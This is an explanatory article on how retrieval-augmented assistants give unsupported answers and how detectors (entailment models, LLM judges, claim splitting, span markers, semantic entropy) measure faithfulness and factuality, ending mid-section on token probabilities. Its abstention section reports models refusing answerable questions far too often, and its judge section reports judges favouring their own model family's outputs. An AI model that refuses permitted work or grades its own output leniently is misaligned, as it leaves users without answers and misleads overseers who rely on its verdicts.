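# Detecting unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented assistants and measuring factuality against a baseline

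## How these assistants work and what counts as an unsupported answer

A retrieval-augmented assistant fetches passages from a document collection and has a language model answer questions from them. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020, and it is now a common way to build customer-support and in-house search tools. The model can use private documents that were not in its training data, and when a policy changes, the operator edits a document instead of retraining the model. Retrieval reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them, because the model can still misread the right passage or add a detail that the passage does not contain.

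At least one company has had to pay for a wrong answer from its support chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had relied on a chatbot's advice that customers could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's own webpage ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02. The airline did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence of a fault in retrieval.

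### From documents to an answer

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) use a pipeline with the usual steps, which they built to resemble those in industry. Software splits each document into passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software stores these lists in a search index. The documents and the index together make up the knowledge base. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A second model reranks these passages by their relevance to the question. The top few go into the prompt of a language model, which writes the answer.

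The running example is an insurer's help assistant. One document in its knowledge base contains the rule "cancel within 14 days for a full refund; after that a £35 fee applies". A customer asks what it costs to cancel after three weeks. If every step works, the search finds that rule and the assistant replies that the fee is £35.

First, the documents may lack the correct answer because the insurer never wrote the rule down, or raised the fee without updating the page. Splitting the documents into passages can also cause errors. If the split falls at the semicolon, the second passage begins "after that a £35 fee applies" and never mentions cancelling, so a search about cancellation may miss it. Leung and colleagues found a real case. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their assistant missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country".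 Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how many answers are lost at this step. With passages of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and short leftovers thrown away, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer before any search took place, compared with 3 when passages were 140 tokens long.

The assistant then searches for relevant passages, and it may retrieve the cancellation rule for travel cover when the customer holds a car policy. Fetching more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but can make the answers worse. When Muthyam raised the number of passages from two to five, the share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%. The share of exactly right answers rose from 45.5% with two passages to 48.1% with three, then fell to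 36.7% with five. The language model was small and old, with room for only 512 tokens, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current assistants, but the result does show that finding the right passage doesn't ensure that the model uses it correctly.

Last, the model may misread a good passage or invent something. In the study by Leung and colleagues, one of the assistant's answers included a patient history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in the retrieved records.

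Leung and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over 832 wrong answers to English questions about finance, law and medicine. It attributed 239 to splitting, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the language model. Only 34 were mainly fabrication, while 178 were misreadings. These counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible step in just 57.8% of cases and attributed errors to the language model more often than they did. The counts also leave out faults in the documents themselves. Still, fabrication could account for most of the wrong answers only if it were badly undercounted, and many of the others would pass a check against the retrieved passages, such as an answer that accurately repeats the travel rule to a car customer.

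### Five answers to one question

The table lists five replies the insurer's customer might get after the search has returned the passage with the cancellation rule.

| Type of answer | Reply | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | "A £35 fee applies." | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicted | "You can cancel free of charge." | No, the rule contradicts it | No |
| Partly invented | "A £35 fee applies, and your refund arrives in five working days." | Only the fee | No, refunds take two weeks |
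| Supported but out of date | "A £35 fee applies", after the insurer has raised the fee to £45 | Yes | No |
| True but absent | "A £35 fee applies, and you can cancel by phone." | Only the fee | Yes |

The third column shows faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved passages support an answer. The fourth shows factuality, which is whether the answer is true, whatever the passages contain. An unsupported answer has at least one claim (a statement that can be checked on its own) that the retrieved passages contradict or do not contain. The free cancellation, the five working days and the phone line therefore make their answers unsupported. The £35 is out of date but does not make its answer unsupported, because the retrieved passages contain it.

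Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. Some authors instead distinguish "intrinsic" errors, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" errors, which add claims the source does not contain. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several such schemes that overlap but don't match, so a published "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error it includes.

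Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the difference formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer. The answer fails on faithfulness if it has any claim for which R ⊭ c, meaning that R does not establish c. It fails on factuality if it has any claim for which R ⊨ ¬c, meaning that R contradicts c, or any specific claim that is untrue. The two rules give different verdicts on a true detail that the reference lacks, such as the insurer's phone line. In their experiments, telling a language model to grade by one rule rather than the other changed its verdicts on the same answers. Their references were short quiz answers, which they could assume were right. An insurer cannot assume that about its own documents. If the page still has the old fee, a correct reply of "£45" contradicts R. Checking factuality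 in a live assistant therefore requires a source of truth outside the knowledge base.

Operators usually measure faithfulness, mainly because the question, the passages and the answer are all in the assistant's logs, and a program can compare them without knowing the actual fee. Valjakka and colleagues observe that faithfulness is often the intended target in retrieval settings. An insurer, for example, wants replies that it can trace to its own terms. A correct reply from another source may be out of date next month, and the insurer would have no document to update to correct it.

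Assistants often answer correctly without support from the retrieved passages. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if they contain enough to give a plausible, definitive answer to the question. The models they tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, partly from training knowledge and partly through lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), researchers deleted the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. Their comparison system refused to answer 76.7% of the time and gave a wrong, unsupported answer 12.8% of the time, which leaves about a tenth of the questions answered correctly. A faithfulness check would count most of these correct answers as failures.

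More seriously, a faithfulness check passes an answer from an out-of-date page every time, until somebody corrects the page. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency explicitly allows for passages that contain a wrong answer. A faithfulness check also passes answers that quote the wrong policy accurately and answers that are supported but irrelevant. For example, "You can cancel within 14 days for a full refund" is faithful to its source but would mislead a customer who is already in the third week.

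### Abstention as a third outcome

If the search does not find the cancellation rule, the assistant should reply that it cannot answer from its documents. This reply, called an abstention, is neither a supported nor an unsupported answer, so Joren and colleagues sort replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations.

Telling an abstention from an unsupported answer takes some care. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about features of the game Minecraft that were newer than the documents available to them. When asked about the strength of copper horse armor, one model replied that the passages listed only other materials and did not contain the answer. Another replied that the item did not exist and so gave 0 points, and a third, working without retrieval, invented a figure of 8 (the real one is 4). Only the first reply counts as a correct abstention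 in their scoring. In the insurer example, the equivalent of the second reply would be "we do not allow cancellation after 14 days", given only because the search had found no rule. Some replies also decline and then answer anyway, as in "I cannot find the fee, but it is usually around £35". *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts these replies in a separate category. Under the definition above they are unsupported answers, because the second half makes a claim that is not in the passages.

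Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% on the Minecraft questions that the documents could not answer, though letting the models search up to two more times lowered it to 46.4%. Joren and colleagues had earlier found that retrieval reduced abstention, from 100% of questions to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies tested different models on different kinds of questions. Joren and colleagues used questions with known answers, where fewer refusals are partly a good thing, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted refusals only where refusing was right.

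An operator can also easily lower an assistant's error rate through abstention, without improving its answers. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 1,000 questions and 100 of the answers are unsupported. If the insurer has it refuse a random half of the questions, about 50 unsupported answers remain and the error rate per question falls from 10% to about 5%, but about 450 customers lose a good answer. The error rate per answer given stays at about 10%, so random refusals don't improve it. However, an operator can still lower that rate by having the assistant refuse everything except the easy questions.

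Published results also show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on short factual questions without retrieval. The first answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The second answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Among the questions each model answered, the error rates were about 54% and 76%, so abstention explains much of the gap but not all of it. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which also tests models without retrieval, two models were each right on 38.80% of questions but had hallucination rates of 30.00% and 58.67%.

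Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing, because a refusal scores no better than an error. But training a model to refuse can easily make it refuse too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model trained with a reward of just 0.05 for refusing did so 99.9% of the time. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that others had trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Models can also refuse too often without special training. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 refused 25.9% of questions whose passages contained the answer. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator also publishes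 the abstention rate, preferably with an estimate of how many of the refused questions could have been answered from the documents.

### Detectors, flags, sensitivity and specificity

Nobody can read every answer a busy assistant gives, so operators use detectors. A detector is any automatic method that marks answers, claims or spans of text as unsupported, and each mark is called a flag. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of supported answers that it leaves unflagged. Some authors, including Valjakka and colleagues, instead report the two error rates, which are the false-negative rate (one minus sensitivity) and the false-positive rate (one minus specificity).

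If a sample of 1,000 of the insurer's answers, excluding abstentions, contains 100 unsupported ones, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 of them and also 90 of the 900 supported answers. The flag rate, the share of all answers flagged, is 17%, while the true error rate is 10%. More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 89% of the answers correctly.

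Sensitivity and specificity both depend on what counts as an error. A perfect faithfulness detector would flag three of the five answers in the table: the free cancellation, the five working days and the phone line. If errors are instead judged by factuality, the same detector would flag two of the three false answers and leave one of the two true ones unflagged, giving a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 50%.

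## Checking an answer against the passages it was given

Four kinds of detector compare an answer with the retrieved passages. Entailment models score whether a passage implies a sentence. Prompted judges are general language models instructed to grade the answer. Claim pipelines split the answer into statements and check each one. Span markers highlight the words that lack support. All four test faithfulness, so they need the exact passages that went into the assistant's prompt. An operator who logs only the question and the answer cannot run any of them.

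### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. To check the insurer's assistant, the operator supplies the cancellation rule as the first text and a sentence of the answer as the second. "A £35 fee applies" should score close to 1 and "You can cancel free of charge" close to 0. The operator then picks a threshold, often 0.5, above which a sentence counts as supported. These models typically have a few hundred million parameters, so the operator can run them on its own hardware with little compute.

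Entailment models' verdicts on single sentences are unreliable. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) ran two of these models, DeBERTa-NLI and HHEM-2.1-Open, over the same 9,226 claims. They found almost the same share of claims supported (51.2% and 52.1%) but gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of them. Because each model found about half the claims supported, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Two detectors can therefore report nearly the same rate of unsupported claims while disagreeing about which claims are unsupported.

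Scoring a whole answer at once causes a different problem, because one invented detail may barely lower the score of an answer that is otherwise right. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from the software company Vectara that gives one score to the full answer. In a test of 408 answers, every answer the model flagged was unsupported, but it flagged only 26.9% of the unsupported answers.

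Long passages are also hard to check. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) split documents into three-sentence windows, score each window against the claim and keep the highest score. With more windows, it is more likely that one scores well just because it shares words with the claim, so they use the scores only as a second check.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge receives the passages, the answer and usually the question, and returns what the prompt asks for, such as a pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, or a list of claims with a verdict on each. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring software, recommends yes-or-no decisions because a grading scale leaves the difference between a 3 and a 4 undefined. Its sample prompt accepts paraphrases as support and does not treat hedges or "I don't know" as claims.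 It also includes a rule to reject anything the passages do not state or directly imply, even if it is true. Without that rule, judges tend to pass true statements that the passages don't support. For example, a judge might accept "you can cancel by phone" because insurers usually have a phone line, even if the passages don't mention one.

Judges are slower than entailment models. In *LatentAudit* (2026), a GPT-4o judge took about 5.3 seconds per query, which is a long time to keep a customer waiting. Judges suit checks that run after the reply has been sent, and Langfuse suggests judging only 5 to 10 percent of live traffic.

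Their verdicts can also depend heavily on the rest of the system. In *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (2026), GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 41% of items when the researchers swapped only the embedding model used for search, while GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts less often. Some of the changes may have been correct, since a different search can return different passages. Still, an operator who changes the search should not assume that the judge's error rate stays the same.

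Partial errors are harder for judges to catch than complete ones. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in a set of passages, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer from the altered text. The same models then judged each answer against the original passages. They flagged 84.6% of the answers that repeated only the false value, but 66.7% of those that gave both the false and true values.

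### Whether judges favor their own family

Operators often use one company's models both to write answers and to judge them, and several studies have found that this biases the results. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output was their own. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times more likely to pass a failure of its own than one by an unrelated model. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

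The bias also appears when judges choose between two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own output. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. The likely reason is familiarity, since text from their own family was easier for judges to predict. That would explain why hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts, a problem that does not arise when a judge checks one answer at a time.

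The experiment by Selvam and Ghosh is the most relevant evidence for retrieval, because its judges checked facts against passages instead of choosing a favorite answer. They compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with the other two models' verdicts on the same answers. The model that wrote the answer was 0.5 points less likely to catch the planted error, a difference indistinguishable from zero. However, it flagged answers without the planted error 4.3 points less often than the others did. Selvam and Ghosh do not interpret this gap as leniency, because their labels recorded only the planted error and the answers could contain others. But none of the 25 flags on these answers that they reviewed by hand was a plain false alarm, so a model that flags its own answers less often may be missing some real errors.

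A weak judge can produce the same pattern without any favoritism. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot with 30 test cases, a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge scored Claude Haiku 4.5's answers 0.10 higher than a second model's. The difference disappeared when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers, which suggests that the Haiku judge had been too lenient with both. Anyone comparing two models should therefore repeat the comparison with a second judge, preferably from another company.

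### Splitting an answer into claims

FActScore, a method from 2023, uses a language model to split a biography into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Ragas, an open-source library, popularized the same idea for retrieved passages. Its formula is

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer.

One of the insurer's replies was "A £35 fee applies, and your refund arrives in five working days." A language model might extract three claims from it: a cancellation fee applies, the fee is £35, and the refund arrives in five working days. The cancellation rule supports the first two and contains nothing about the third, so faithfulness is 2/3, or 0.67. The formula doesn't specify how finely to split the answer, and other reasonable splits give different scores.

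| Claims extracted from the same reply | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| A £35 fee applies; the refund arrives in five working days | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| A fee applies; it is £35; the refund arrives in five working days | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| A fee applies; it is £35; you will get a refund; it arrives in five working days | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The last row also depends on a judgment call. The rule does not state that a customer who cancels late gets the rest of the money back, though most readers would infer it.

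Such differences are common. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences. In *DnDScore* (2024), Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze scored the same biographies in several ways. The average score was 33% when they checked bare claims and up to 62% when they added context to the claims. The higher score is not necessarily better, because a fact repeated as context in several claims can count as correct several times.

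Claims are hard to check without their context, though. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, a sentence about an influential film director yields the claim "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The insurer has a subtler version of this problem. Suppose the assistant replies, "If you cancel in the first week, the fee is £35." That contradicts the rule that cancelling is free for 14 days. But if the pipeline extracts only "the fee is £35", the judge finds a £35 fee in the passage and passes the claim. Missing context can also make a correct claim fail. If the search has also returned the travel policy, which has a £20 fee, the judge may compare "the fee is £35" with the wrong policy.

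A manual check of extracted claims might miss this. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented its answer, and 13 made no sense on their own. But "the fee is £35" makes sense on its own, even after losing the condition that made the original sentence false.

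*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps such conditions attached to the claim. The software stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, plus any qualifiers for time, place or exceptions. The insurer's wrong reply would become "cancellation, costs, £35" with the qualifier "in the first week". The checker reads the whole claim and then identifies the wrong part for the operator. A claim with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, so this reply would score 1 out of 2. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, a small improvement on the 0.085 and 0.090 of two earlier methods.

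It is less clear whether splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. When Dey and Collomosse had models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, accuracy fell by as much as 27.6 points compared with a single direct prompt. A further check of the extracted evidence against the full claim recovered about half of the losses. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation. On one dataset, splitting helped when each part of a claim came with its own evidence, but not when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. A pipeline that pastes all the retrieved passages next to every claim resembles the second case. A more certain benefit of splitting is that it shows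 an editor which statement to fix.

### From claims to a verdict on the answer

MiniCheck and RT4CHART both fail a whole text if any claim in it is unsupported, while Ragas reports the share of claims that are supported. One invented claim lowers that share less in a longer answer. The score is 0.50 if the answer makes two claims and 0.95 if it makes twenty. An operator who accepts anything above 0.9 would pass the longer answer, although the customer may act on the invented claim in either case.

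However, the strict rule raises more false alarms as answers contain more claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6% of fully supported answers with three claims and 18% of those with ten. In *ragR* (2026), a version of Ragas agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of faithfulness items. If errors are again independent, a checker that is right about 90% of statements gets all ten statements in an answer right only 35% of the time. In the pilot for *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Ragas gave all 20 hand-labelled answers a score below 1, including the five that the author had judged clean, and no other threshold separated the clean answers from the rest. The sample is tiny, but an operator should check whether clean answers also score below 1 before treating any such score as an error.

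Abstentions need a separate scoring rule. A reply such as "I cannot find the fee in our documents" contains no claims about the policy, so the formula divides by zero. Langfuse's sample code gives such replies a score of 1.0, so abstentions raise the average unless the operator counts them separately.

A good faithfulness score is also little evidence that the search worked well. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares 113 configurations of an assistant and finds no correlation between their Ragas faithfulness scores and how well they ranked the relevant passages.

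### Claims that need several passages

RT4CHART, built by Yu and colleagues, addresses both long contexts and claims whose support is scattered. A language model first splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time, without seeing the passages. The software then cuts the passages into windows, by default 25 sentences long and overlapping by 10, and a judge compares each claim with each window. A claim is provisionally labeled as contradicted if any window contradicts it, supported if no window contradicts it and at least one supports it, and "not in context" otherwise.

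The judge then checks every claim again, against all the passages together. If the first pass found support or a contradiction in a window, the judge also gets that window as a hint, but it must find its evidence from scratch. Finally, the software applies the strict rule and flags the answer if any claim is contradicted by the passages or missing from them.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about a free trial. One of its five claims is that verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days. Three sentences together support this claim: one limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets its length. A two-sentence window can't hold all three, so the first pass labels the claim "not in context". The second pass combines the sentences and corrects the label. Another claim, that the trial includes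 priority email support, has no support in any of the passages, so both passes label it "not in context".

They tested the system, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled answers. One has 408 answers and the other 2,675. The results below are given as precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are truly unsupported, and F1, which combines precision with sensitivity and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

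| Detector | Test set | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 408 answers | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| One direct prompt to GPT-4o mini | 408 answers | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Vectara | 408 answers | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| RT4CHART | 2,675 answers | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| Vectara | 2,675 answers | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the 83% improvement on the smaller set over Vectara, the strongest existing detector they tested. Most of that improvement comes from simply using a language model as the judge, since a single prompt to the same model scores 0.727. The pipeline is much better than the single prompt at locating errors, with an F1 of 0.404 for marking the right words, compared with 0.081. Checking all the passages together raised sensitivity on the smaller set from 0.655 to 0.718 but did not improve overall F1 on the larger one.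 The larger set may also inflate the scores of methods that use language models, because a language model chose which of the original labels the researchers reviewed.

The system costs about one US cent per answer. Its accuracy depends on the window size and the model. Shrinking the windows from 25 sentences to 15, with the same overlap, cut precision on the larger set from 0.772 to 0.636. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised sensitivity on that set to 0.992, but a third of the flags were false alarms. Yu and colleagues also report that the system raises false alarms when passages repeat or contradict each other, and that it sometimes misses an answer that turns a tentative statement into a firm one.

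A checker that combines passages can also accept a claim that they don't support. Dey and Collomosse describe claims whose parts each have a source, but the sources describe different situations. If the insurer's travel page promises refunds in five working days and its car page sets the £35 fee, a checker could find support for every part of the partly invented reply, even though car refunds take two weeks. They also describe evidence that seems to support a claim but is subject to a condition stated elsewhere. For instance, the next paragraph of the policy might deny the refund to anyone who has already made an insurance claim. Their method does not catch omitted conditions like this one.

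### Entities and arithmetic

Many harmful errors are a single wrong name, date or amount. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore check names, numbers and noun phrases one by one. For each of them, the software finds the best-matching stretch of the passages and computes three scores: how closely the wording matches, how close the two are in meaning according to an embedding model, and how far their numbers overlap. If N(s) is the set of numbers in the phrase and N(e) the set in the evidence, the third score is

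|N(s) ∩ N(e)| ÷ |N(s) ∪ N(e)|.

The insurer's rule, used here as the evidence, contains the numbers 14 and 35. "Five working days" scores 0 because 5 is not among them. "£35" scores 1/2 because it matches one of the two. An invented fee of £14 would also score 1/2, so the method relies on its other scores to distinguish a correct amount from a number that belongs to something else.

The software then repeats the scoring after small changes, such as removing punctuation or the best piece of evidence, and treats support as less reliable if its score drops sharply. This guards against accidental matches, and omitting this step reduced accuracy more than omitting any one of the three scores. But a fact that appears in only one passage, such as the insurer's fee, would presumably score poorly when the software removes that passage.

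Jia and colleagues use these scores to train a language model that copies out the answer and puts tags around unsupported entities. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unsupported answer as more suspicious than a random supported one, where guessing gives 50%. With Llama 2 13B as the trained model, AUROC was 87.9% on RAGTruth, 88.1% on HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) and 86.7% on DelucionQA (questions about car manuals). The strongest rival method reached 84.6%, 83.1% and 85.0%. The trained model was less reliable at identifying which entities in an answer were unsupported, with an entity-level AUROC of 78.3% on RAGTruth.

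In one of the paper's examples, the passages give Masherbrum's height as 7,821 meters and Khunyang Chhish's as 7,823. The answer states both heights correctly but calls Masherbrum the taller mountain. The error is in the comparison, which is neither a name nor a number. The trained model instead tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", although the passage gives exactly that height for that mountain.

Arithmetic causes similar trouble. If a customer has paid £200 and the assistant replies "you will get back £165", that figure follows from the fee, but no passage states it. A judge that requires an explicit statement will reject this correct answer, while a more lenient one may accept a wrong sum. Human annotators miss such errors too. When Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth, a quarter of the 3,540 errors they newly marked were slips in numbers or logic, such as turning 95 passengers and 5 crew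 into "100 passengers and 5 crew".

Splitting a numerical claim into parts does not reliably help. It improved results considerably in *QuanTemp* (2024), where comparisons were among the hardest claims to check. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made results worse because some of the sub-questions drew the model away from the main point. An operator whose assistant often quotes refund amounts could instead extract them and recompute them with ordinary code.

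### Marking unsupported spans

A span marker reads the passages, the question and the answer together and returns the parts of the answer that lack support. In the insurer's partly invented reply, it should highlight "five working days" and leave the fee unmarked. The first such models were trained largely on RAGTruth. According to *LUMINA* (2025), RAGTruth has 15,090 training examples and 2,700 test examples. The answers come from six models, and the labels mark the exact words that are wrong.

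LettuceDetect, a 2025 model that marks unsupported spans, caught only 23.3% of the unsupported answers among the 408 relabelled ones that Yu and colleagues used, though 92.1% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. Its training labels may partly explain the misses. The original annotators marked 86 errors in those 408 answers, compared with 865 after relabelling, and a model trained on labels with such gaps may learn to overlook the same errors.

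Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, made new training data from 74,285 correct answers about software code, the output of programming tools, research papers and other documents. In half of them, a language model replaced a few words with something false, so the exact position of each error was known. The researchers then trained two detectors. The smaller has 307 million parameters, reads up to 8,192 tokens and labels every token of the answer as supported or unsupported. The larger has 2 billion parameters, reads up to 32,768 tokens and also names the type of error. Both are small enough to run without paying for a commercial model.

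The larger detector reached an F1 of 0.689 for marking the right characters across all the test data. On code it scored 0.60, compared with 0.17 for an earlier LettuceDetect model and at most 0.22 for large language models prompted as judges. This comparison favors the new detector because it had trained on planted errors of the same kind, while the judges had seen no examples. On RAGTruth, where the errors are real, the detector reached an F1 of 81.8% for flagging whole answers, though this was measured against the original labels, which have gaps.

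Cutting off the passages also hurts span markers. When Kovács and colleagues built the code examples, they had to add definitions from other files, because correct names would otherwise have looked invented. An insurer whose policy documents exceed the detector's limit will get false alarms for the same reason. Span markers also don't show why a phrase is highlighted, so an editor has to search the passages to find out. And they can only mark words that are in the answer. If the assistant tells a customer about the full refund but leaves out the 14-day limit, the answer has no phrase for the missing condition, so the detector can only mark the refund itself or nothing.

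## Checking an answer by resampling or by reading the model's internal signals

Sampling methods generate several answers to the same question and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the answer may be unsupported. Internal-signal methods use numbers from inside the model as it writes, such as the probability of each word or how strongly each word depends on the passages.

### Asking the same question ten times

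The best-known sampling method is semantic entropy. Its usual source is Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in Nature, building on a 2023 paper by three of them. They sample ten answers to a question, with the model's randomness set high enough for the answers to vary. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "A £35 fee applies" and "You would pay £35" count as one meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score is

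semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the groups. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose the insurer asks its assistant ten times what it costs to cancel after three weeks. If nine answers give £35 and one gives £0, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If four answers give £35, three give £0 and three give £45, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 1.09. Entropy ranges from 0 when all ten answers match to 2.30 when all ten differ. The operator picks a threshold and flags questions whose entropy is above it.

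Each question gets a single score, so in the first example the one wrong answer gets the same low score, 0.33, as the other nine answers. SelfCheckGPT, a self-consistency check from 2023, avoids this by testing whether the other samples agree with the answer the customer received.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0% over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 69.1% for entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping by meaning. However, Farquhar and colleagues ran these tests without giving the models any passages, because with passages the models made too few mistakes to study. They also scored answers as right or wrong, not as supported or unsupported. Grouping causes some false alarms. In one of their examples, the method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

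Long answers take more work to check, because two samples may agree on one claim and differ on another. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a language model write questions that would be answered by each claim, and sampled three new answers to each question. An insurance reply with three claims would need at least nine more answers.

### When every sample repeats the same error

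Semantic entropy targets errors that change from one sample to the next. Farquhar himself warned, in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. Retrieval makes consistent mistakes more likely, as Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, explains with a short formula:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, passages) × P(passages | question),

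summed over the sets of passages that the search might return. If the search returns the same set every time, the sum has one term. Resampling then varies only what the model writes from those passages, and more samples cannot reveal that the passages are wrong.

In one of Julka's examples, the question is which pharaoh a temple at Abydos honors. The search returns text about the neighboring temple, and the model answers "Ramesses II" five times out of five, although the right answer is Seti I. Julka sampled GPT-4o mini five times per question on six sets of questions. With an ordinary embedding search, 59% of the 280 wrong answers came with no disagreement among the samples, so checking for disagreement could have caught at most 41% of them. The share of errors without disagreement ranged from 9% on clinical questions, where there were only 11 errors, to 84% on yes/no/maybe questions. On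 one of the sets, 68% of the errors still showed no disagreement with 20 samples per question. Some of these errors may have had causes other than the search, such as the model misreading a good passage the same way each time.

An empty search can also make resampled answers agree. Julka ran a stress test on clinical questions in which the assistant could search only a graph of linked facts, with no fallback. In all 48 cases where the resampled answers agreed but were wrong, the search had found nothing and the model had answered from its training. A program can catch these cases with much less computation by checking whether the search returned any passages.

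For the insurer, the most worrying case is the page with the old fee. All ten samples would give £35 and the entropy would be 0, even after the fee had risen to £45. The same happens if every search for a car customer returns the travel policy. Resampling can also miss unsupported claims that come from training, since a model may add "you can cancel by phone" to every sample. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that an answer is faithful or true, though high entropy is still a useful reason to check one.

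Julka gets better results by combining signals. When the samples agreed, the passages supported the answer and the graph linked the answer to the question, 91.9% of answers were right, compared with 69.7% overall. But only 7.7% of answers passed all three checks.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Perplexity summarizes them for a whole answer of n tokens:

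perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

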